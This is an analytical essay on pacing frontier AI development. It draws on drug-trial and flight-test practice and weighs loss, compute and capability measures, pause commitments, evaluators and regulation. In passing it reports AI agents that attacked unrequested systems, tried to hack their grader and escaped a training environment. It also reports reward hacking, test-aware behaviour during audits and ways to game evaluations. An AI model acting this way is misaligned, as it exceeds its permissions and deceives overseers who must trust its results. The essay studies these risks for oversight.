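Serious harm is rare in phase I trials with healthy volunteers. The Pfizer analysis covered 394 trials conducted between September 2004 and March 2011, according to Pharmacy Times' *Early-Stage Drug Trials Deemed Safe for Healthy Patients*. Bonate and colleagues report that 11 of the 34 serious events among its 11,028 volunteers were related to the drug, seven to study procedures and 16 to neither. That is about one serious drug-related event per 1,000 volunteers. They also cite a review of 475 trials with 27,185 participants, in which the typical trial had no severe events.

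These averages include many trials of drugs that people had already taken, so they understate the uncertainty of a first dose. They also cannot separate the effects of low starting doses, sentinels, stopping rules and better hospital care, because trials use several of these at once. The Pfizer trials began before TGN1412 and continued after the first European guideline, so a single rate for the whole period does not show what the guideline changed.

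Regulators also could not tell whether a new rule worked by comparing disasters before and after it. Suppose the rule halved the rate of one severe incident per 1,550 first-in-human trials implied by RAPS's count. In the next 3,100 trials, regulators would expect one disaster instead of two, but they would have a 14 percent chance of seeing none even if the rule did nothing. They would need about 70,000 trials under each set of rules to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the improvement by the usual statistical standard. At the pace of 2005 to 2016, each set of trials would take about 250 years.

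Regulators would learn faster if they counted the trials that stopped early. According to *New approaches needed to make sure Phase I trials are safe*, Duff's group found that nobody could look up past trials halted for safety reasons, and it asked companies and regulators to find a way to share such data. If regulators had records of how often a sentinel fell ill and how many people were waiting for the same dose, they could estimate how many injuries the wait had prevented.

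## What to measure when AI systems are scaled up

Doctors raise the dose and flight-test teams raise dynamic pressure in flutter tests, but AI developers have not agreed on which quantity to raise in steps. A bad choice can hide how large a step is, as when TeGenero set the first dose of TGN1412 by body weight and overlooked how much of its target the drug would bind.

A company builds a large language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of an enormous body of text. In reinforcement learning (RL), it attempts tasks such as writing code, and training strengthens the behaviour that earns high scores. The company can calculate how much computing a run needs before it starts, but it can measure how well the model predicts text only after pretraining. What the model can do is the measure most closely related to the danger, and the company can measure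 it only by testing the finished model.

### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. For a standard language model it is roughly

C ≈ 6ND

N is the number of parameters, the values that training adjusts, and D is the number of tokens, the words and word fragments in the training text. Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations.

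Lawmakers like to use training compute as a measure because a company can calculate it from its own plans. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set the threshold at 10²⁶, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report.

The same report describes how the 10²⁶ threshold has begun to fail. On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took far less. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10²⁶ in a single run, because better algorithms now account for most of the gains. Since June,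 Anthropic has wanted the threshold lowered to 10²⁵. That would help for a while, but if better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given ability each year, any fixed threshold will be eight times too high after three years.

Effective compute corrects for this by multiplying the actual compute by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since some reference date. A run of 5 × 10²⁵ operations with algorithms eight times as efficient counts as 4 × 10²⁶. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates the efficiency gain by comparing the capabilities of finished models with the compute used to train them. A developer can get an earlier estimate from small training runs, but it has to assume the gain will be the same at full size.

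Neither version includes the compute a model uses once it is running. A user can let the same model reason for longer or try a problem many times, which can make it more capable without further training. The total for one run also leaves out the experiments that led up to it.

### Pretraining loss and Pachocki's proposal

Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. If the model gives the correct token xᵢ a probability p(xᵢ), based on the tokens before it, the loss over n tokens is

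L = −(1/n) Σ ln p(xᵢ)

Perplexity is e^L, where L is the loss. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Lower is better for both measures.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026) that developers adopt perplexity as a shared measure. He argues that most AI techniques merely harness the intelligence that comes from training a good predictor. A good predictor is also a good compressor, because a text to which a model assigns probability P can be stored in about −log₂ P bits. He believes that surprising new abilities come mainly from progress in compression.

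Pachocki also published OpenAI's values for log-perplexity, another name for the loss. They fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for recent models. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. He expects further "transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.70, but says he does not know what they will be.

He therefore wants developers to agree on common limits, "based on perplexity and other measurements", and to cross each one only after reaching a specific milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI. His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which developers read the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, backed the idea, according to *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (Reuters, 2026). But *OpenAI's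 chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that Pachocki did not say where the first limit should be.

Loss is a practical measure for tracking scale-up because it sums up broad ability in one number and keeps falling after models have mastered most ordinary tests. Developers can also measure it before reinforcement learning begins, so they could stop before the stage where a model learns to act on its own.

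They may have little time to agree. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the AI evaluation group METR, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. In November, an unreleased OpenAI model had a loss of 0.732. From there, the loss would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months at the faster rate or about 17 months at the older one, and 0.68 in about four months or 28 months.

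The faster rate may not last. *gw's Shortform* (2026) suggests that OpenAI neglected pretraining for two years, then applied its accumulated research and unused compute all at once. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR has since widened its estimate of the speed-up to between four and ten times, depending on how the trend is fitted.

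### Similar loss, different capability

Kaplan replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed OpenAI's data, published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but gave three reasons why it would make a poor limit.

The first is that loss does not register what a model learns from reinforcement learning. Kaplan compared loss with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number. The table sets his figures, as 机器之心 gives them, beside the scores that Epoch AI publishes for the same models:

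| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index | Epoch AI's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128.3 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.3 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 146.8 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 | 130.0 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 | 134.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 | 141.6 |

OpenAI trained o1 and o3 with far more RL than GPT-4o, and they scored 15 to 22 points higher with almost no change in loss. GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the four OpenAI models but scored 12 points below o3. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Epoch AI's scores support Kaplan here, since their margins of error (131 to 139 for GPT-4.5 and 144 to 149 for o3) do not overlap.

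*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Kaplan's conclusion that loss tends to give "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound", but a safety limit depends on the upper bound.

The trends in loss and test scores have also diverged. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, about when developers turned to reasoning models and RL. OpenAI's loss hardly changed in those years. In 2026 the loss began to fall much faster, but neither Epoch AI's index nor METR's shows a matching change in trend. Three METR researchers suggest, according to Techkoll, that this may be because models also differ in how well they use additional output tokens, so test scores can rise while the loss barely changes.

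Loss is still informative. Between Anthropic's Fable 5 and its strongest internal model of November 2026, the loss fell from 0.250 to 0.225 and the score rose from 169.9 to 186.3. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov tried to separate the effects of loss and release date by using both to predict the scores of 19 models whose weights anyone can download. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, which is 52 percent of the 13.3 points a year gained by the best such models.

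If the same holds for the leading companies, a limit on loss would slow progress by about half at most. The slowdown might be smaller, because companies that could no longer improve pretraining would put more effort into everything else. A slowdown of that size could still be worth having, but models would keep becoming more capable while their developers stayed within the limit.

### Gaming the number

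Kaplan's second objection is that developers could make the loss look worse while giving up almost nothing. Customers pay for what the finished model does, and RL can restore any ability that seems to be missing when the pretraining loss is slightly worse. A company could change how it reduces the size of training updates near the end of pretraining, or add a second training goal. It could do this without intending to cheat, because a limit would favour engineering choices that happen to raise the loss.

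Loss can be a poor measure of ability. In Ivanov's extreme example, a model that never writes the letter Z has infinite perplexity but could be brilliant otherwise. If a model gives a probability of 10⁻²⁰ to one harmless symbol that makes up a thousandth of all tokens, each appearance adds about 46 to the total loss. The average loss then rises by about 0.046, which is more than OpenAI's models improved in two years at their old pace. An auditor could find this trick by looking at the loss for each token, but would have more trouble detecting the ordinary-looking choices Kaplan describes.

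A company that wanted a low score on a capability index could test its model without the model's best tools or with little time to reason, and report the result honestly. Kaplan overlooks this option in arguing that the company would have to make its product worse or lie. An outside evaluator would therefore have to be able to run the tests independently.

Even honest companies cannot yet compare their losses, partly because their tokenisers, the programs that cut text into tokens, work differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total −ln P of 900. If one model's tokeniser cuts the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other's cuts it into 1,250, their losses per token are 0.90 and 0.72. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, warns that Claude models use more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so the same limit per token would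 stop Anthropic first.

OpenAI employees replied that the correction is easy, and the arithmetic is simple. If the passage has 4,500 characters, dividing 900 by 4,500 gives 0.20 for both models. Comparing companies is harder, because OpenAI measures its loss on its own computer code and Anthropic uses different data. Faisal notes that only the shapes of the two curves can be compared, not their heights. To set a common limit, the companies would have to measure loss on the same text, and none of them could have trained on it. Ivanov's study suggests that the kind of text may matter less, because web pages, code and a mixture of other material gave much the same result.

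OpenAI's tokeniser also changed between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, mentions a concern that the published curve may not correct for this. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the whole shape of the curve might be an artefact, which Mowshowitz doubts but grants is possible.

### Whether a limit on loss would make training riskier

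Kaplan's third objection is that limiting pretraining would push companies towards smaller pretrained models with much heavier RL, which he considers more dangerous. Anthropic runs thousands of RL environments, the simulated tasks in which a model earns its scores. If an environment rewards the wrong behaviour, intense training can teach the model to chase scores in ways nobody intended. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), Anthropic has evidence that flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents.

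Kaplan also published results from an automated audit for misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour a model's developers did not intend. Lower scores are better. Of four models that entered the later training stages together, Haiku 5.5, the smallest, scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 scored 3.10, Opus 5.5 scored 2.79 and Fable 5.2 scored 2.67. He infers that stronger pretrained models learn more from alignment training.

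He calls this evidence preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness that it was being tested, so it may have behaved better for the auditors than it would elsewhere. The comparison also doesn't test his main claim, that a limit on loss would make training riskier, because the four Claude models differ in capability as well as in size. To show that, Anthropic would have to compare two equally capable models, one with strong pretraining and light RL and the other with weak pretraining and heavy RL.

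OpenAI has reason to fear the opposite, because its researchers found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less for a chain-of-thought monitor to read. Kaplan accepts this and concedes that Claude Mythos 5.1 was better than earlier models at controlling its written reasoning on request, but he expects the models that act as monitors to improve too. Neither company has shown which danger grows faster.

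Other critics worry that companies could use the time under a limit to find better ways to train models, and then take a much larger step than before when the limit rises (Lorica, 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*). Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, wants limits on AI research as a whole for this reason, and prefers caps on compute to caps on perplexity.

### Measured capability

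Tests of the finished model measure the hazard most directly, because they can include the dangerous task itself or a safe imitation of it. But most tests are useful for only a few years. Understanding AI gives the example of MMLU, a set of exam questions on which GPT-3 scored 43.9 percent in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4 percent in 2023. About 6.5 percent of the questions contain errors, so a model cannot legitimately score much above 93 percent, and companies have stopped reporting their scores on it.

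Epoch AI's index avoids this ceiling by giving every model a capability C and every test a difficulty D on the same scale. In its simplest form, the method assumes that the chance of success is

P = 1/(1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where a sets how sharply success rises with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time. Harder tests can replace old ones without breaking the scale, as long as some models have taken both. Even so, METR is finding the abilities most relevant to AI research harder to measure as models improve, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report.

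A score also depends on how hard the testers try. Anthropic tested Claude in its best internal configuration but tested OpenAI's models only as the public can use them, so the comparison probably favors Claude. A weak test can make a dangerous model look safe, just as weak shaking made some aircraft look free of flutter. By the time of the test, the model already exists, and its developer may have begun using it for research.

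For these reasons Kaplan proposes keeping loss as an early warning and adding a general capability score after training, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Pachocki also wanted "other measurements" alongside perplexity, so their proposals are closer than the exchange might suggest. Both want developers to coordinate their pace, and their companies have both committed to letting independent evaluators work inside them.

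Combining measures would catch cases that one alone would miss. If the limits were a loss of 0.89 and a capability score of 145, GPT-4.5 would have crossed the loss limit and o3 the capability limit. But the capability limit would have caught o3 only after it was trained, and neither number corresponds to a particular danger.

### Predicting which ability appears where

Developers can forecast loss unusually well. Kaplan helped to show in 2020 that it follows a simple curve as compute grows:

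L = L∞ + A/C^α

L∞ is the part of the loss that no amount of compute can remove, C is training compute, and A and α are constants that researchers fit to small training runs. If α is 0.05, ten times the compute removes about 11 percent of the loss above L∞. A company can therefore predict a large model's loss before training it, if its methods stay the same.

The curve does not show which abilities a model will have at a given loss. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development, said of OpenAI's chart that nobody on Earth had predicted where each capability would fall on it. Such a broad claim is hard to prove, but it is consistent with Pachocki's statement about the 0.68 to 0.70 range. OpenAI matched abilities such as expert-level cybersecurity to points on the curve after its models had them. GPT-4o and o3 have nearly the same loss, so no forecast from loss alone could have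 distinguished their abilities.

Part of the reason is that loss is an average over all kinds of text. Suppose a dangerous skill affects one token in 10,000, and a model's probability of getting those tokens right rises from 1 to 90 percent. The model has gone from almost useless to competent at that skill, but its average loss has fallen by only (ln 90)/10,000, or about 0.00045. That is about a fiftieth of the reduction in loss that OpenAI's models used to achieve in a year.

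Long tasks can also make steady progress look sudden. If a task has 50 steps and the model must get every one right, a success rate of 90 percent per step gives it a 0.5 percent chance of finishing. At 98 percent per step the chance is 36 percent, and at 99 percent it is 61 percent. A cyberattack with many stages could therefore go from nearly impossible to likely within one or two model generations, even if each component skill improves smoothly.

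A capability index does somewhat better, because it can predict success on tasks whose difficulty researchers have measured. If current models complete a dangerous task 10 percent of the time, its formula gives an estimate for the next model. If they never complete it, the estimate is poor. A model that fails 100 times in a row could still have a true success rate of about 3 percent, and a user who tried 100 times at that rate would have a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Researchers can't apply the formula to an ability that nobody has thought to test, because they have no estimate of its difficulty.

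## Step size, waiting periods and the power to stop in AI development

If a developer cannot predict which abilities a larger model will have, it needs to test often enough to find them early. The leading companies first put testing intervals in writing in 2023. Anthropic (2023) planned to test its models for dangerous abilities each time effective compute had grown fourfold. Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* quotes OpenAI's plan to evaluate models at every twofold increase during training. Google DeepMind's first framework, in May 2024, aimed for a test at every sixfold increase.

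### Test intervals and safety buffers

A test at every fourfold increase in effective compute may come too late, because a model can become dangerous soon after passing one. Anthropic therefore wanted a safety buffer, so that its tests would detect warning signs well before the dangerous ability appeared. Suppose the warning signs appear at effective compute W and the danger at B times W. If the company tests each time compute grows by a factor of r, one test always falls between W and rW, so it catches the warning in time as long as B is at least r. The signs therefore have to appear by a quarter of the dangerous amount of compute with a fourfold interval, or by half with a twofold interval.

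These intervals get shorter in calendar time as progress speeds up. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, gives an example in which effective compute grows ninefold in a year. At that pace, a fourfold increase takes about seven and a half months. If the pace doubles, effective compute grows 81-fold in a year and a fourfold increase takes less than four months, so testers have half as long to do the same work.

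### What became of the promise to pause

Testing protects people only if a bad result changes what the company does next. In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause scaling or delay release if its models advanced faster than its safeguards. It ranked models by AI safety levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs, and each higher level required stricter security and safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described this promise as a commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe unless adequate safeguards were in place.

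Anthropic gave up the unconditional promise in February 2026. Its policy now separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says of the recommendations that Anthropic "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The company explains the change as a collective action problem. If one developer pauses while others carry on, those with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful developer loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that this has not happened yet, so it loosened the rule before competition forced it to. It has kept a conditional version of the promise, under which it aims to follow the recommendations where it is confident that the other relevant developers are doing so too.

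The recommendations also now use written arguments instead of fixed safety levels. Anthropic thinks it is too early to specify which tests will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, and asks developers to make a strong case for safety instead. It concedes that developers may have very different ideas of good risk assessment. This flexibility is a drawback for outsiders, who can check whether a company tested at a fourfold increase much more easily than whether its argument was strong enough.

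OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* similarly says the company may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Both companies' rules can therefore loosen when competitors take more risk, which is when the rules matter most. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has only two risk levels, high and critical, where the 2023 version had four. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary, argues that the lower two were useful even though they restricted nothing, because they gave people a scale for comparing models.

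### The proposals of autumn 2026

By September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted the whole industry to slow down. He gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). First, AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer, mainly because models were helping to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and had tried to hack the program that graded their work. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

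Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because models then could not act coherently on their own or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so researchers could have learned little from them about those dangers. Today's models can do both. He believes developers could greatly reduce the risk if they had an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability and spent it making models behave as intended.

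*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) proposes principles for legislation and announces some voluntary first steps. Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at making later models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait. Anthropic also moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company reassigned more than 100 technical employees to safety work, and that Amodei denied that any particular incident had caused the delay. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company has also paused the general release of new advanced models.

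In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, make a different proposal. They want developers to agree on limits to how capable AI becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, but a developer would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each one. Like Pachocki, they suggest perplexity as the shared measure. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, adds that the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Altman and Brockman do not say where that limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

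The measures differ in what brings them to an end:

| Measure | Length | Ends when |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's wait before a new model helps build later ones | 14 days | The time is up |
| The wait Amodei proposes for law | 60 to 90 days at first | The time is up, unless an agency has lengthened it |
| Anthropic's delay of its next pretraining run | At least six weeks | Anthropic is satisfied with its safety and security |
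| OpenAI's proposed limits | Not set | The developer has shown sufficient safeguards |

### What each wait can reveal

The 14-day wait serves mainly to slow self-improvement. Anthropic's commitment includes no test that the model must pass before the wait ends. According to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), Amodei argues that even a limited delay stops a new model from immediately starting work on the next generation, and says that Anthropic may lengthen the wait over time.

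Testers could still learn a lot in two weeks. Automated tests can run many tasks at once, and if a model misbehaves in one task out of 1,000, testers who run 3,000 have a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. But problems that appear only in projects lasting a month would not show up in time. Kinniment and colleagues also find it increasingly hard to measure the abilities a model uses in AI research, which are the most relevant to this wait.

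Work that depends on people takes longer still. METR needed 11 weeks to study how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic. An investigation of that length would fit within a 90-day wait but not a 60-day one.

A longer wait also slows progress more. Suppose a company trains a better model every 90 days. With a 14-day wait, the company can use each new model for research for 76 of the 90 days before its successor arrives. With a 90-day wait, it cannot use a model for research until the successor exists. Research continues with older models during the wait, so a 14-day wait delays the next generation by less than 14 days.

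The six-week delay to pretraining is instead meant to give Anthropic time to protect its model weights, the files that contain a trained model, and to improve alignment before the next large step. This delay does have a condition, because Anthropic will extend it if the company is not satisfied by January, but Anthropic also decides whether the condition is met.

OpenAI's proposal is closer to a stopping rule, because the developer would have to show that it had met certain conditions before continuing. But Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls it a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. The criticism is fair to the current proposal, since a company that judges its own safeguards can always find them sufficient. The monitoring condition could become a real test if researchers set a minimum detection rate in advance, then had models misbehave on purpose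 in a controlled setting and counted how often the monitors caught it.

### Slowing down or stopping

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström thinks slowing down is not enough. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 km/h to 85 when he needs to stop. Häggström assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of models will pass before Anthropic can no longer stop its own AI. A 14-day wait for each generation would then add 84 days in total.

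On the same assumptions, waits of 60 to 90 days would add about 12 to 18 months, which matches the extra year or two Amodei hoped for in September. With 14-day waits, it would take 26 generations to add a year. Both calculations overstate the delay, because they assume that research stops during each wait.

Amodei rejects halting AI development entirely as infeasible and undesirable. He does not want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first, he expects great benefits in medicine and science, and he believes that companies can build AI safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He also argues that a leading company can get its rivals to adopt safer practices, because they copy whatever attracts the best recruits. Häggström answers that anyone on track to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whatever competitors do.

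They disagree partly about what one company could achieve by stopping. If Anthropic stopped with a three-month lead and its nearest rival continued at its old pace, the rival would reach the dangerous level about three months later than Anthropic would have. Stopping would gain more time if other companies followed or governments stepped in. Häggström's camp, whose slogan is "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness", hopes for this. The same reasoning shows why Amodei wants a law for the longer wait. A company with a three-month lead might be able to wait 60 days once on its own without losing its lead, but probably not for every generation.

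When Anthropic raised the idea of a pause in June 2026, Scientific American quoted a sceptic who said that Elon Musk would never slow down. Musk responded favourably to Amodei's plan in September, but a favourable comment is easy to make. OpenAI's conduct is more informative about how companies behave. That month, it paused training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped from its closed training environment. The pause came "at a real competitive cost", which OpenAI cites as a reason for shared rules, but it shows that a company can stop alone for a while.

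Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects mainly to letting companies set the pace. He accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine but thinks it comes second to commercial ambition, since Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's share sale. The company went public on 19 November, 11 days before Amodei announced the 14-day wait. Karpf also expects Anthropic to revise its proposals whenever they get in its way, and the fate of its 2023 promise to pause supports him. But he goes too far in claiming that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself. In the September essay, Amodei called on governments to require outside evaluators at other companies, and in the November one he asked for laws on audits and speed limits.

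### What embedded evaluators can see and do

For now, company leaders decide whether to train a model, hold it back or use it for research. The main check Amodei proposes on them is the embedded evaluator, an outsider with ongoing access similar to an employee's. Evaluators would verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess finished models and how the company trains them. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators. The role Amodei describes does not include a veto over a training run or a release.

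Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that those supervisors have influence because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. He also expects money to weaken the evaluators' independence, because Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year and an evaluator working alongside its staff for a fifth of that will eventually apply for one.

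METR's work at Anthropic shows how much outsiders can learn under such an arrangement. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and held about 15 interviews, according to *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic provided its models for free. The information Anthropic shared included data on pretraining and reinforcement learning, test scores of internal models and forecasts for a future one, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). But *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

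METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the report, and that METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether important findings depended on the missing material. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its conclusions about risk, saying it could help other developers move faster. That concern is reasonable if the aim is to slow the race, but the removal means readers have to take much of METR's judgement on trust.

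### A threshold near the measured value

The missing evidence matters because Anthropic may already have crossed one of its own thresholds. Its policy calls for stronger protections if AI capabilities advance twice as fast as expected without significant help from AI, and if automated research plausibly explains much of the increase. METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's capability index had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration.

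The measurement is uncertain enough that careful people can disagree about whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold of 2. METR's Ajeya Cotra thinks it has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

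Anthropic's public risk report in August was more definite than the private version, describing the acceleration as "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. Without outside access, the public would have seen only the more reassuring statement.

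Anthropic would not have to stop if it crossed the threshold. The policy instead sets out plans for better security, fuller records of internal AI development and regular checks on how its models behave. The 2023 policy would have required Anthropic to pause if it had crossed a threshold without the required safeguards.

Outside reviewers can also correct a company's reasoning, but sometimes only after the model is in use. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report on Claude Opus 4.6 and found its evidence inadequate. Among other problems, Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, partly because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release. If that evidence had shown a higher risk, METR could have reported it but had no power to withdraw the model.

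### What governments can stop

The US government has already restricted access to AI models without a dedicated law on frontier AI. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* reports that in June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest frontier models, citing undefined national security concerns. The order limited who could use those models but did not prevent Anthropic from training the next one.

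The European Commission has wider powers. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that, since the 2nd of that month, the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the European market and fine providers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers are clearest when a company offers a model in Europe. They may do little about a model that a company uses only for its own research, which is the use Anthropic's 14-day wait covers. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think the law's research exemption covers even dangerous internal tests.

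*The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), published by the AI policy publication Transformer, describes three major proposals from members of the US Congress, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a company to get approval before releasing an advanced model, but by then the company may have been using the model internally for months.

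The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would go further. It would place government evaluators inside the companies, which addresses Karpf's complaint about evaluators without state backing, and would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take effect after 18 months. If METR's estimate is right and the pace holds, Anthropic's models would by then have made about as much progress as three years at the old rate would have brought.

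## Does stepwise testing transfer to AI?

The US Air Force has applied stepwise flight testing to AI. The X-62A, a heavily modified two-seat F-16 at its Test Pilot School, can take commands from experimental software instead of a pilot. Since December 2022, AI agents, which are programs trained by machine learning, have flown it. General-purpose AI is a harder case because its developers know less about what it must not do than the X-62A's engineers knew about the aircraft before they let an agent fly it.

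### AI agents in the X-62A

*Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes teams moving from software simulation to simulation with real hardware, and then to live flight. The agents taught themselves to dogfight in billions of simulated runs. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*, those simulations at first had no rule against overloading the airframe, and engineers added one before the agents flew real aircraft.

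Edwards Air Force Base's *DoD artificial intelligence agents successfully pilot fighter jet* reports 12 flight tests in December 2022, all against simulated opponents. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA (2023), found some differences from the simulations but no major problems. In September 2023 the X-62A, flown by AI agents, met a real F-16 flown by a human. The agents first flew defensively, then attacked, and finally flew nose to nose, coming within 2,000 feet at 1,200 mph. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports 21 test flights in all, while Air & Space Forces Magazine reports 21 before the dogfights.

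Two safety pilots aboard the aircraft could disconnect the AI. An automatic system of "safety trips" also monitored more than 200 limits. If the aircraft approached one, the system would disengage the experimental software, steady the aircraft and hand control to a safety pilot. The school's chief test pilot, Bill Gray, told The Air Current that every test had counted as "low risk", meaning no riskier than normal flying in an F-16.

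This protection let the team change the agents quickly. Engineers reprogrammed them almost daily and changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. Aerospace America reports that they often made changes overnight and uploaded them while the aircraft was taxiing or airborne. Edwards credits the safety trips with letting one team fly updated agents again within hours. The team tested each new version mainly by flying it within fixed limits that dated from the late 1990s.

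The pilots never had to take over, but that is only modest evidence of the agents' reliability. Even 21 flights without a takeover by one unchanged agent would be consistent with a takeover rate of up to 13 percent per flight, and these agents kept changing. In 2024 the school's commandant said there was still no civil or military way to certify machine learning for flight-critical systems, according to The War Zone's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air*.

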